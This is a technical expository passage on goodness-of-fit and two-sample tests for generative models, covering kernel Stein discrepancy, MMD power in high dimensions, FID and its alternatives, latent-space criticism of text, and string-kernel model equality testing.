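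Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020) report in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions* that half the average squared difference between such scores is 0.000000038. With a Gaussian kernel, KSD² is therefore less than 0.0000001. With σ = 1, chance alone would give an estimate of about 0.000002, even with a million data points. They also computed the Stein witness for two kinds of kernel and five bandwidths, and it was almost zero in every case, so a better kernel would not solve the problem.

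The MMD test does not have this problem. With the same kernel, the true MMD² is about 0.18, while chance alone would give about 0.014 with 100 points in each sample.

With a suitable kernel, the KSD is zero only when the distributions are equal, provided the average squared difference between the scores is finite. If two scores agree everywhere, log p(x) − log q(x) is constant, and the constant must be zero because both densities integrate to 1. The blindness is still possible because, when almost no data connect two clusters, the data provide almost no evidence about whether the constant is the same in both.

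The test also fails to detect a cluster that exists only in the model. Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023), in *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, drew 1,000 points from one cluster and tested them against a model with two equal clusters. When the clusters were 6 or more standard deviations apart, the test rejected the model about 5% of the time, as often as it would reject a correct model. It misses the extra cluster because, like held-out likelihood, it evaluates the model only at real points. The test does easily detect a real cluster that the model lacks, because the model's score is badly wrong at the points in that cluster.

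### Proposed repairs

Liu, Duncan and Gandy move the data by random jumps between clusters before testing them. The jumps leave the model's distribution unchanged, so if the model is correct, the data still follow it afterwards. When the model's cluster proportions are wrong, the jumps distort the data in a way the score can reveal. In the two-cluster example, this raised the test's power from about 5% to nearly 100%. But the critic first has to find the model's clusters, which is much harder for photographs than for points on a line.

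Wenliang and Kanagawa add noise to the data and flatten the model's density to match. This makes the statistic more sensitive to isolated clusters, but it still could not reliably identify the right proportions. It also cannot distinguish two normal distributions that differ only in variance, so they suggest using it after an ordinary KSD test.

*Correcting Mode Proportion Bias in Generalized Bayesian Inference* (Afzali, Muthukumarana and Wang, 2025) multiplies s_p(x)f(x) + f′(x) by a weight that is larger where the density is low. The paper uses this to fit Bayesian models and reports better estimates of the mode proportions. The method is not suitable for a test as written, because a weight that varies with x breaks Stein's identity. Integration by parts leaves a term containing the weight's gradient, so the test would reject even a correct model given enough data. Applying the weight to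 f before differentiating restores the identity, but the result still depends on a difference in scores that is almost zero wherever there are data.

Adding enough noise to make the clusters overlap is more promising. If the noise has a standard deviation of 6, the scores at −6 become 0.18 for the model and 0.04 for the data, so they depend on the proportions. A critic could add noise to held-out data and test them against the model's density with the same noise added. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that the insensitivity to proportions remains at any noise level that leaves the clusters separate. Matching second derivatives of the log density doesn't remove it either.

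This also helps explain how diffusion models, which learn scores, can get proportions right, as *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) reports. According to *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026), Dennehy and colleagues link the correct proportions to accurate scores at the noise levels where clusters overlap.

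The simplest safeguard, when the critic can sample from the model, is to run a two-sample test as well.

### Which generative models supply a score

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| RBMs and other energy-based models | Available without Z |
| Normalising flows | Available, because the density can be computed and differentiated |
| Diffusion models | A network estimates it at each noise level |
| GANs | Usually none, because the samples lie on a thin surface and have no density |
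| Language models | No gradient, because tokens are discrete |

For a diffusion model, a Stein discrepancy tests the network's estimated score, but the images also depend on the sampling procedure, which can introduce its own errors. For text, *A kernel Stein test of goodness of fit for sequential models* (2022) replaces the gradient with ratios between a sequence's probability and those of similar sequences, and Z cancels in these ratios too.

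Recent work has mostly made the test easier to use. Gao and Arias-Castro (2026) provide software for independent and serially dependent data in *Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Stein Sampling in R*. *Nyström Kernel Stein Discrepancy Tests* (2026) applies the landmark approximation already used for the MMD. The models tested are often still small. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method*, a 2026 monograph, illustrates the test with an RBM, as the original experiments did ten years earlier.

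### Learned Stein critics

A neural network can replace the kernel's family of functions. Training then maximises

E[ s_p(x)·f(x) + ∇·f(x) ] − (λ/2) E‖f(x)‖²

over the data, where ∇·f(x) is the version of f′(x) for several dimensions and λ penalises large outputs. The best possible f is (s_p(x) − s_q(x))/λ, the gradient of the log density ratio divided by λ. A classifier estimates the log ratio itself, using samples from both sides. The learned Stein critic needs only data and the model's score, but it inherits the blindness to proportions.

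*Revealing irregularities through distributional discrepancies in latent space via Stein-witness estimation* (Simsek, 2026) uses such a critic to search simulated particle collisions for a new heavy particle, which would appear as extra events in a narrow range of masses. The method, RIDDLE, fits a density to ordinary events outside that range and uses it to predict the background inside. It then trains a network u on the unlabelled events inside the range, with f equal to the gradient of u. With λ = 1, the ideal u is the log ratio of background density to data density, plus a constant, so low values mark regions with more events than expected from background alone.

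The critic's strongest responses overlapped with the regions containing the simulated new particles, which Simsek plotted only after training. At a threshold that let through 1% of background events, RIDDLE kept 61% of the signal events, compared with 47% for LaCATHODE, an existing classifier-based method. A version trained on known signal events kept 71%.

To criticize a generative model, one would use the model's density in place of the background density, and low values of u would then mark what the model underproduces. But RIDDLE's results don't test the Stein critic alone, because its training also compares real events with generated background events and its final ranking combines u with two other quantities. When the signal was rare, networks chosen for the best Stein loss on validation data often detected it less well than networks trained for a fixed time.

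## Why the tests weaken in high dimensions

Most of the worked examples so far had one or two dimensions, but a handwritten digit from MNIST has 784, one per pixel, and a colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072. With the same number of held-out points, all the methods described above tend to lose power as the dimension d grows, at a rate that depends on how the samples differ from the data.

Kernel and distance tests also lose power as the dimension grows, though many researchers once believed they didn't. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, attributed this belief to a confusion between estimating the MMD and testing whether it is zero, and to simulations that made the testing problem easier as the dimension grew.

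### An accurate estimate can still give a weak test

Gretton and colleagues proved that the error in estimating MMD² shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of points in each sample. Their bound does not depend on the dimension, but this does not mean that the test works as well in 1,000 dimensions as in one.

For some problems, being able to estimate a quantity well means being able to test it well. For example, deciding whether a normal distribution has mean zero is easier than estimating the mean. But the true MMD² can shrink as the dimension grows, and an estimation error of 0.001, which hardly matters if the true value is 0.1, hides a true value of 0.0004.

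### Adding dimensions without adding evidence

A simulation that varies the dimension must specify how the difference between the two distributions changes with it. Suppose both are normal with variance 1, and in one dimension their means differ by 1. In d dimensions, the experimenter could shift every coordinate by 1 or only the first. Gretton and colleagues shifted every coordinate, and the power fell only slowly. In a later paper, Gretton and others shifted only one, and the power fell quickly. Reddi and colleagues point out that neither paper justified its choice.

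One proposal is to keep the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence fixed as the dimension d grows. The KL divergence is the average, under one distribution, of the log ratio of the two densities. It measures how much evidence each point would give, on average, to someone who knew both densities. For normal distributions whose coordinates are independent with variance 1, it is half the squared distance between the means. Shifting the mean of one coordinate by 1 therefore gives a KL divergence of ½ in any dimension, while shifting all of them by 1 gives d/2, so each point carries on average 1,000 times as much evidence at d = 1,000 as at d = 1.

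In three two-sample experiments, the MMD test lost power as the dimension grew, even though the KL divergence stayed fixed. Two compared distributions that differed by a shift in one coordinate, one using normal distributions and the other Laplace. In the third, one coordinate had a variance of 4 in one sample and 1 in the other. The power declined at every bandwidth tried, across a wide range.

This comparison isolates the effect of dimension, but a real model's errors may grow with the dimension. If a model makes every pixel 0.1 standard deviations too bright, the squared distance between the means is 0.01d for d pixels. That distance rises from 1 at 100 pixels to 10 at 1,000, so the error becomes easier to detect. Fixing the KL divergence is appropriate when the error stays the same size as irrelevant dimensions are added.

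### The mean shift worked out

Suppose two normal distributions have variance 1 in each of d independent coordinates and differ only by a shift of 1 in the first coordinate. The kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), where σ is the bandwidth.

1. For two points from the same distribution, the difference in each coordinate is normal with variance 2. Averaging the kernel over one coordinate gives (1 + 2/σ²)^(−1/2), so the average over all d coordinates is A = (1 + 2/σ²)^(−d/2).
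2. For points from different distributions, the shift multiplies this average by exp(−1/(2(σ² + 2))).
3. Therefore MMD² = 2A(1 − exp(−1/(2(σ² + 2)))). Since 1 − exp(−u) is close to u when u is small, MMD² ≈ A/(σ² + 2).

With σ = √d, A is close to 1/e, which gives

MMD² ≈ 1/((d + 2)e).

This is about 0.0036 at d = 100 and 0.00037 at d = 1,000. No other bandwidth gives an appreciably larger MMD² here, and the median heuristic picks a bandwidth of the same order, about √(2d). (The formula in Reddi and colleagues is for this kernel, although their experiments section writes the kernel without the 2.)

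With 100 points in each sample and no true difference, the unbiased estimate of MMD² has a standard deviation of about 0.0010 at d = 100 and 0.00033 at d = 1,000. The standard deviation falls by a factor of about three, while the true MMD² falls by a factor of ten, so the test loses power. At the 5% level, its power is about 90% at d = 100, 30% at d = 1,000 and 10% at d = 10,000.

A small bandwidth makes matters much worse. The table shows the results for d = 100, again with 100 points in each sample.

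| Bandwidth σ | True MMD² | Standard deviation by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ | 9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.000005 |
| 3 | 0.0000039 | 0.0000023 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.00078 | 0.00025 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.0036 | 0.0010 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0.0019 | 0.00055 | 3.5 |

Two typical points in 100 dimensions lie about 14 units apart, so a kernel with bandwidth 1 gives nearly every pair a similarity of almost zero. Doubling the bandwidth from 10 to 20 halves both MMD² and its noise, so the power hardly changes. For Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel, Reddi and colleagues found that even the median heuristic's bandwidth is too small and that one proportional to the dimension works better.

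### The price of not knowing the direction

The kernel does not cause this loss of power. In *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) compared kernel and energy-distance tests with high-dimensional tests designed only to detect a difference in means. When the distributions differed only in their means, all these tests had the same power in large samples. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, no test can have more power against shifts of a given size in an unknown direction.

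A critic who knows more about the shift can use a more powerful test. In the example with d = 1,000 and 100 points per sample, comparing only the first coordinate would detect the shift almost every time. If she knew that the shift affected a single coordinate but not which one, she could test all 1,000 at the 0.005% level and still detect it more than 99% of the time. But if a shift of the same total size were spread evenly over all the coordinates, each would move by only 0.03, and her test would reject about 7% of the time. The MMD test has 30% power in both cases.

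The sample size needed to detect an unknown mean shift grows moderately with the number of dimensions d, roughly as √d. To keep the power at 90%, the critic needs 100 points per sample in 100 dimensions and about 280 in 1,000.

### What distances can still reveal

Differences other than a mean shift can be much harder to detect. In high dimensions, the distances between points become nearly equal. The distance between two standard normal points averages 1.1 in one dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.9. In 1,000 dimensions it averages 44.7, but the standard deviation is still about 1.

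Over such a narrow range, a smooth kernel is almost linear in the squared distance, so the MMD depends mainly on average squared distances. These averages depend only on each distribution's mean and total variance (the sum of its variances over all coordinates). The average is twice the model's total variance for two model points and twice the data's total variance for two data points. For a model point and a data point, it is the sum of the two total variances plus the squared distance between the means.

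*A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (Chakraborty and Zhang, 2019) shows that the energy distance detects only differences in means and total variance when the dimension is high. *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Zhu and Shao, 2019) proves similar results for permutation tests that use the energy distance or the MMD with Gaussian and Laplace kernels. If both samples have the same means and total variance, these tests lose much of their power as the dimension grows with the sample size fixed. They may keep some power if the correlations between coordinates differ enough. If the sample size also grows, but much more slowly than the dimension, their power ends up no higher than the significance level.

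Suppose every coordinate of the data is standard normal, while the model independently sets each coordinate to −1 or 1 with equal probability. A histogram of any single coordinate would show the difference. But the means and variances match and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so a test based on ordinary distances eventually has no power as the number of coordinates grows.

The L¹ distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two points' coordinates, solves this problem. Per coordinate, it averages 1.13 between two data points, 1.00 between two model samples and 1.17 between a data point and a model sample, a pattern that a test can detect. The L¹ test responds to differences in the distribution of each coordinate, but Zhu and Shao show that it loses power if the samples differ only in how the coordinates depend on one another. Chakraborty and Zhang therefore propose a distance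 that compares small groups of coordinates, which can also detect differences in dependence within a group.

*Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) emphasises that these results apply when the dimension is far larger than the sample size. With more data, tests can detect other differences. *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics* (2026) describes work by Yan and Zhang showing that whether a test can detect differences in means, then variances and correlations, then higher-order features depends on the kernel and on how fast the sample grows relative to the dimension.

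An experiment in *Bellman Contraction under MMD* used a difference that is about as well hidden as possible. Both samples consist of corners of a d-dimensional cube, where each coordinate is either positive or negative. One distribution contains the corners with an even number of negative coordinates, and the other contains those with an odd number, like the two colours of a checkerboard. If the critic leaves out any one coordinate, the rest have the same distribution in both samples.

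In this example, two points from the same distribution always differ in an even number of coordinates, and two from different distributions differ in an odd number. In 16 dimensions, a smooth kernel has nearly the same average over even distances as over odd ones. One experiment used 100 points from each distribution and 50 kernels based on powers of the distance, with exponents from 0.2 to 2. By dimension 16, none of the kernels detected the difference. Kernels with larger exponents, which come closer to comparing means, failed at lower dimensions.

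But multiplying the signs of all 16 coordinates gives +1 for every point in one sample and −1 for every point in the other. A critic who knew to compute this product could tell the samples apart with only a few points. The experiment did not include Gaussian kernels, but a small Gaussian bandwidth would not have helped, because each distribution has 32,768 corners and 100 points rarely include two at the same corner.

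### A limit for every test

The minimax separation rate describes the best that any test can do. For a fixed class of possible differences, it is how large a difference must be before some test can reliably detect every difference of that size in the class. A common measure of size is the L² distance, the square root of the integral of the squared difference between the two densities.

If the difference between the densities has smoothness s (roughly, s derivatives of limited size), the smallest reliably detectable L² distance shrinks in proportion to

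n^(−2s/(4s + d)).

English and colleagues prove that no test can achieve a faster rate over the class of smooth differences they study. Detecting a difference half as large requires 2^((4s + d)/(2s)) times as much data. For s = 2, that is about 5 times as much in one dimension, 23 times in ten and 134 million times in a hundred.

These figures describe the hardest differences in the class, and smoother ones are easier to detect. With smoothness s = 25 in a hundred dimensions, halving the detectable difference takes only 16 times as much data. But detecting every moderately smooth error in the raw pixels would take more images than anyone could collect, with any test.

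The rate does not depend on the dimension if differences are measured by the MMD itself. Maillard and Saumard (2026), in *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference*, show that a permutation test with a bounded kernel reliably detects any MMD above a constant times 1/√n, in any dimension. According to *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Kim and Schrab showed that no test can improve on this rate. Tests still lose power against a mean shift with fixed KL divergence, because its MMD keeps shrinking as dimensions are added. *Regularization vs. Convolution* also notes that an MMD test whose kernel stays fixed as the sample grows does not achieve the best rate for L² differences, though modified versions do.

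Generating more model samples raises a test's power, but only to a limit. Choi and Kim note that the L² rate depends on the size of the smaller sample. In the mean-shift example with 100 held-out points and 1,000 dimensions, replacing 100 model samples with an unlimited number raises the power from 30% to about 70%, and raising it further takes more held-out data.

### How each approach fares

The table gives each approach's approximate power on the mean-shift example at the 5% level with 100 held-out points. All but the Stein test also use 100 model samples.

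| Test | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages along the shifted coordinate | 100% | 100% |
| Difference in averages along a random direction | 11% | 6% |
| MMD with σ = √d | 90% | 30% |
| Classifier, half the data for training | 53% | 14% |
| Stein test with σ = √d | over 99% | 70% |

A predictive check reduces each data set to one number, so its noise need not grow with the dimension. Average brightness is as easy to check in an image of a million pixels as in one of 784. But a single statistic can miss many more kinds of error in high dimensions. The first two rows of the table show how much the result depends on which statistic is chosen. Critics rarely choose at random, and someone who knows how image generators tend to fail will get much better results than those in the second row.

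Witness functions become unreliable even before the test loses its power. With σ = √d, the witness in this example is nearly linear, and its slope points along the difference between the two sample means. The true shift has length 1. Sampling noise adds a random vector of length about 1.4 at d = 100 and 4.5 at d = 1,000. The slope therefore points about 55 degrees away from the true shift at d = 100, where the test still rejects 90% of the time, and about 77 degrees away at d = 1,000. A critic who looked at the samples with the highest witness values would see patterns due more to chance than to the model's error.

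A smaller bandwidth would not help. With σ = 1 at d = 100, a typical pair of points has a similarity of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so both density estimates consist of isolated spikes.

A classifier must learn the direction of the difference from its training data. The classifier in the table gives each test point the label of the nearer training average. Using the true means, it would be right 69% of the time in any dimension. With 50 training points from each side, its accuracy falls to about 59% at d = 100 and 53% at d = 1,000, and only 100 points remain for testing whether this is better than guessing. A network designed for images may need less training data, since it does not treat the difference as equally likely to lie in any direction in pixel space.

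The Stein test does better because it uses the model's exact score and has no noise from model samples. Here its power matches that of an MMD test with unlimited model samples. The true KSD² stays close to 0.37 at both dimensions, but the standard deviation of its estimate under a correct model rises from about 0.05 to 0.16, so the Stein test also weakens, and its power is about 17% at d = 10,000.

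### Does the number of pixels matter?

The usual reply is that real data have far fewer dimensions than the format they are stored in. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, and most arrangements of pixels look like static. The manifold hypothesis, which Stone invokes for generative models, is that the data lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension inside the space of all possible images.

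If that surface is flat, the argument is exact for any kernel that depends only on distance. Suppose ten numbers determine each image, and the map from those numbers to the 784 pixels preserves distances. The kernel matrix is then the same as in ten dimensions, so the test has the same power, which is more than 99% for the mean shift with 100 points per sample.

Maillard and Saumard describe a similar effect for a test based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, among functions whose slope never exceeds 1. With n samples in d dimensions, where d is at least three, the smallest distance this test is guaranteed to detect shrinks as n^(−1/d). Halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data in ten dimensions and 2⁷⁸⁴ times as much in 784. But if both distributions lie on a ten-dimensional flat subspace of the 784-dimensional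 pixel space, the ten-dimensional rate applies.

Low-dimensional structure also limits where the results about means and total variance apply. Zhu and Shao assume that the contributions of the many coordinates average out, which makes all distances nearly equal. When a few underlying factors, such as lighting or pen-stroke thickness, change many pixels together, this assumption fails and distances still vary widely.

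Earlier experiments partly support the idea. Lloyd and Ghahramani needed only two principal components out of 784 to reject their RBMs, and Jitkrittum and colleagues needed only one test location to separate papers described by 2,000 word counts. But both differences were large, and kernel tests usually missed the subtler errors of a diffusion model.

The model's samples also need not lie on the same surface as the data. The checkerboard artefacts that made early GAN images recognisable moved the images off this surface, in a direction in which real images hardly vary. An error along the surface is harder to find. Stone warns that in high dimensions a test may fail to distinguish even a large discrepancy along one axis from chance variation, because a sample never fills the space densely enough to reveal the surface. Projecting the data onto fewer dimensions, for example with learned features,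 makes each remaining dimension more informative, but it can hide any error at right angles to the projection.

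## Comparing features of images and text instead of the raw data

To check image and text generators, researchers usually compare features instead of raw pixels or words. A feature map φ, often a pretrained neural network, turns each image or text into a shorter vector. Researchers apply φ to every model sample and every held-out point, then run a two-sample test on the vectors.

The null hypothesis is now that φ(x) and φ(y) have the same distribution, where x is a model sample and y is a real point. If the model is perfect, this holds for every φ, so a rejection is as trustworthy as before, provided the critic fixed φ in advance. But the features can match even when the model and the data differ. Suppose φ counts how often each word occurs in an article, and a model produces text by taking a new article from the real source and shuffling its words. The output is gibberish, but its word counts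 have the same distribution as those of real articles, so a test on the counts will reject this model no more often than a perfect one, however many articles the critic collects.

Features help only if φ preserves the model's error. In the mean-shift example with 1,000 dimensions, the MMD test has 30% power. Keeping only ten coordinates raises its power above 99% if they include the shifted one, and lowers it to 5%, the false rejection rate, if they don't.

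### The Fréchet and kernel distances

The best-known feature score for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Its features come from Inception-v3, a network that learned to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. For each image, FID uses the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before it picks a class. It then takes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors, for the model samples (P) and for the real images (Q):

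FID = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr( Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^(1/2) ),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

FID depends heavily on the number of images. The covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and errors in estimating them push the score up. In *What FID Hides* (2026), the FID between two sets of real CIFAR-10 images is 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) points out that the bias also differs between models, so changing the sample size can change their ranking.

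The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) avoids this bias by using the unbiased estimate of MMD² on the same features, with the polynomial kernel k(x, y) = (x·y/2048 + 1)³. A critic can get a p-value from either KID or FID with a permutation test. FID's bias has little effect on the test because every relabelling has the same sample sizes.

### Different distributions with a distance of zero

The FID formula gives the true Fréchet distance only when both sets of features follow normal distributions. Jayasumana and colleagues ran three standard normality tests on the Inception features of 30,000 photographs, and all three rejected normality with p-values near zero. They had expected this because features from a layer that separates 1,000 classes should form many clusters.

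Two distributions with the same mean and covariance have an FID of zero, apart from estimation error, however different their shapes are. *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana et al., 2024) gives an example that compares a round two-dimensional normal with an equal mixture of four smaller normals centred at (λ, 0), (0, λ), (−λ, 0) and (0, −λ). If the large normal has variance 1 in each direction, the covariances match when each small one has variance 1 − λ²/2. With λ = 1.4, the mixture is four tight clusters, each with a standard deviation of about 0.14, around an empty centre.

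The Fréchet formula gives zero for this pair. So does KID's cubic kernel, because it compares only averages of products of up to three coordinates, and those agree too. A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1 gives a true MMD² of about 0.043, while chance alone gives about 0.013 with 100 points in each sample.

*What FID Hides* repeats the experiment with real features, comparing Inception features of CIFAR-10 images with an artificial two-humped distribution that has the same mean and covariance. With 2,000 points in each set, the FID was 24.5, almost the same as the 24.3 between two real sets. A permutation test based on another statistic detected the difference between the real and artificial features in all 20 repetitions. FID would miss this difference even with a better network. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) notes that every score that reduces the features to a mean and a covariance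 matrix has the same problem.

These examples show that the error is possible, but not how often trained generators make it. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared 41 image generators and found that the Fréchet and kernel distances ranked them almost identically when both used the same features. Changing the network that supplied the features affected the rankings much more.

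### What Inception features overlook

Stein and colleagues first ranked generators without relying on any network. They showed more than 1,000 paid participants single images and asked whether each was real or generated. A generator did well if people often mistook its images for real ones. Diffusion models did best on three of the four data sets and tied with GANs on the fourth, a collection of faces. FID often ranked GANs above diffusion models. Outside the simple CIFAR-10 data set, no common score computed from Inception features correlated strongly with the human results.

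Heatmaps of the image regions that most affected the distance suggested a reason. In photographs of faces, these regions were typically outside the face, and in bedrooms they were usually a single object. Inception had been trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, and its features reflected whichever kind it predicted was in the image. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023) describes related work by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showing that patterns resembling ImageNet classes strongly influence FID.

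The diffusion models might have scored worse on FID because their images lacked variety, which people looking at single images cannot see. Stein and colleagues checked this on ImageNet and found that the GAN GigaGAN had a better FID than many diffusion models, even though the variety of its images within each class was further from that of real photographs.

Most of the disagreement disappeared when DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large image collection, replaced Inception. But this comparison favours features that agree with human judgements of realism, and people are poor at noticing what a generator never produces. The DINOv2 distance also gave more weight to realism than to variety, and it gave a very good score to a diffusion model whose settings made its images more realistic but noticeably less varied.

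Jayasumana and colleagues tested FID on one text-to-image model, Muse, which improves an image in steps. They compared the full model with a version that stopped early, using 1,633 prompts and three raters for each pair of images.

| Measure | Full model | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
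| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Their proposed replacement, CMMD, is an MMD with a Gaussian kernel on features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with captions. CMMD's ranking matched the raters', while FID and KID both gave the worse images better scores. KID is also an MMD, so replacing the Fréchet distance with an MMD was not enough. CMMD differs from KID in both its features and its kernel, so this comparison cannot show how much each contributed, but Stein and colleagues' results point to the features.

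No feature map suits every kind of image. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on evaluating generated radiology images, argues that CLIP, which learned from everyday pictures, lacks the anatomical knowledge to judge medical scans. How well a score tracks image quality also depends on the real images. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* found, in a controlled study of six data sets, that as image quality improved, FID tended to improve when the real images were tightly concentrated but could get worse when they were widely spread. Other features and distances gave the same pattern.

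### On CIFAR-10, the best FID was not the hardest to detect

Wang and colleagues also computed FID for the four CIFAR-10 generators in their zero-flow study, using 10,000 images for each. The GAN, StyleGAN-XL, had the best FID, and the diffusion model ScoreSDE had the second best.

| Measure | ScoreSDE | StyleGAN-XL |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 6.48 | 6.29 |
| Power of flow-based test, trained for power | 32% | 36% |
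| Power of flow-based test, trained to predict displacements | 10% | 23% |
| Power of witness test with automated model selection | 11% | 27% |
| Power of classifier test, log odds | 8% | 14% |
| Power of classifier test, accuracy | 7% | 13% |

The study's three kernel tests also rejected StyleGAN-XL more often than ScoreSDE. Three of the eight differences in rejection rate could easily be due to chance, but the other five are more than twice their standard errors. Both classifier tests and the automated witness test rejected the generator with the best FID more often than any of the other three generators.

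This does not prove that StyleGAN-XL's images are worse, because the tests worked on pixels and could respond to artefacts too faint for people to notice. The two FIDs are also close. But the result fits Stein and colleagues' finding that Inception features favour GANs, and it shows that a lower FID need not mean a smaller detectable difference from the data. For the other three generators, power mostly rose with FID, as it should.

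### Criticism in latent space

For text, a critic may care about structure that can't be seen in any single word, such as the order of an article's sections. One approach is to infer this structure with a second model, then compare it between the samples and the held-out data instead of comparing the words.

The idea comes from checks on models that contain hidden, or latent, variables. Such a model first draws a latent variable z from a prior distribution p(z) and then draws the data point x from p(x | z). Seth, Murray and Williams (2017), in *Model Criticism in Latent Space*, start from the principle that if the model fits, inferences about z should match the prior. The check takes three steps:

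1. For each real point x, draw one value of z from the posterior p(z | x).
2. Pool these values over all the points.
3. Test whether the pooled values look like a sample from p(z).

This works because drawing z first and then x from the model gives pairs with the same distribution as drawing x first and then z from the posterior. Suppose z is standard normal and x is z plus standard normal noise. The posterior of z is normal with mean x/2 and variance ½. Under a correct model, x has variance 2, so the pooled draws of z have variance 2/4 + ½ = 1, which matches the prior. If the real data have variance 6, the pooled draws have variance 6/4 + ½ = 2, and a test can detect the error. The critic must draw z at random from the posterior rather than use its most likely value, x/2, because x/2 has variance of only ½ even under a correct model.

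Seth and colleagues applied the check to 50,000 small patches of photographs, using a model with 16 latent variables per patch. With a normal prior, too many of the inferred values lay near zero. The spread of one variable also depended on the value of another, although the prior made them independent. These two errors led them to try a prior in which all the variables of a patch share a random scale. It fitted much better, though with so much data a test still rejected it.

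Deng, Kuleshov and Rush (2022), in *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation*, extended the method to language models, which have no latent variables of this kind. They use a separate "critic" model P_c to infer z from each text, and then measure how probable that z is:

T(x) = −E log P_c(z), with z drawn from P_c(z | x).

When z is a sequence of M hidden states, the latent perplexity is exp(T/M), where T is averaged over texts. The critic computes it for real and generated text and compares the two.

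Deng and colleagues first experimented with artificial text that had a known structure. Each text passed through 50 hidden states, each with 256 possible values, and each state emitted between 4 and 11 words. The words revealed the state exactly. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 51,200 of these texts and compared it with a hidden semi-Markov model, which has the same structure as the process that produced the data.

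| Source | Word perplexity | Latent perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| True process | 1.99 | 44.30 |
| Hidden semi-Markov model | 2.05 | 47.24 |
| Transformer | 2.28 | 64.80 |

The transformer predicted words almost as well as possible but often moved between states in improbable ways. Word perplexity hardly reflects this, because most words depend only on the current state. The gap between a latent perplexity of 44.30 and the transformer's 64.80 (the figure in the paper's table, though its text gives 66.80) is 0.38 nats per state. Spread over seven or eight words, an error of that size would change word perplexity by only about 5%.

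For real articles, z was the sequence of section types, which a trained classifier inferred from the text. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on scientific papers and on Wikipedia, with and without section titles in the training text. On the arXiv papers, removing the titles raised word perplexity only from 13.94 to 14.13, but latent perplexity rose from 6.72 to 9.52, compared with 3.87 for real papers. On Wikipedia, a common error was repeating the same type of section.

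Human ratings supported the measure. On medical papers from PubMed, annotators gave average coherence scores of 0.88 to the model trained with titles, 0.71 to the model trained without them and 0.87 to real papers. MAUVE, a score based on general-purpose language-model features, was 0.90 and 0.91 for the two models, which would suggest they were equally good.

Other choices of z gave different results for the same models. Generated text differed clearly from real text when z described which people the pronouns referred to, but was nearly the same when z described which topics occur together.

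Larger models did not do better on section order. Without titles, word perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 15.84 for the smallest GPT-2 to 11.99 for the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters, while latent perplexity stayed between 5.47 and 5.75. Real articles scored 4.80. With titles, all four sizes were already between 4.67 and 4.90, so there was little left to improve. The smallest model's 4.67 is below the real articles' score, which can happen when a model overuses the most common section orders. A critic should also treat a latent perplexity that is too low as an error.

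The models tested were very small by current standards, and Deng and colleagues warned that larger ones might behave differently. Applying the same procedure to samples from a current model could show whether it orders its sections like a human writer.

### String kernels and model equality testing

A string kernel measures the similarity of two texts directly from their characters or tokens, without a neural network. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used string kernels to check whether a company that sells access to an open language model really serves that model. Some companies compress a model to save money or add a hidden watermark to its text. The test compares samples from the service with samples from the published model, which take the place of the held-out data.

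Gao and colleagues compare completions only when they answer the same prompt. They tried three kernels:

- The one-hot kernel equals 1 if two completions are identical and 0 otherwise. It can detect any difference in principle, but in a small sample of long completions no two may be identical.
- The all-substrings kernel multiplies the number of times each possible substring occurs in the two completions and adds up the products. It can also detect any difference, but it is slow to compute.
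- The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. "The cat sat" and "the dog sat" have a similarity of 2.

The Hamming kernel has a blind spot that we can work out exactly. Write pᵢ(v) and qᵢ(v) for the probabilities that the two models put token v at position i. For a single prompt,

MMD² = Σᵢ Σᵥ (pᵢ(v) − qᵢ(v))².

The test therefore compares the tokens at each position separately and ignores how they combine. Suppose one model outputs "hot tea" or "iced coffee" with equal probability, and the other outputs "hot coffee" or "iced tea". The two models never produce the same output, but the MMD is zero because each position has the same distribution under both.

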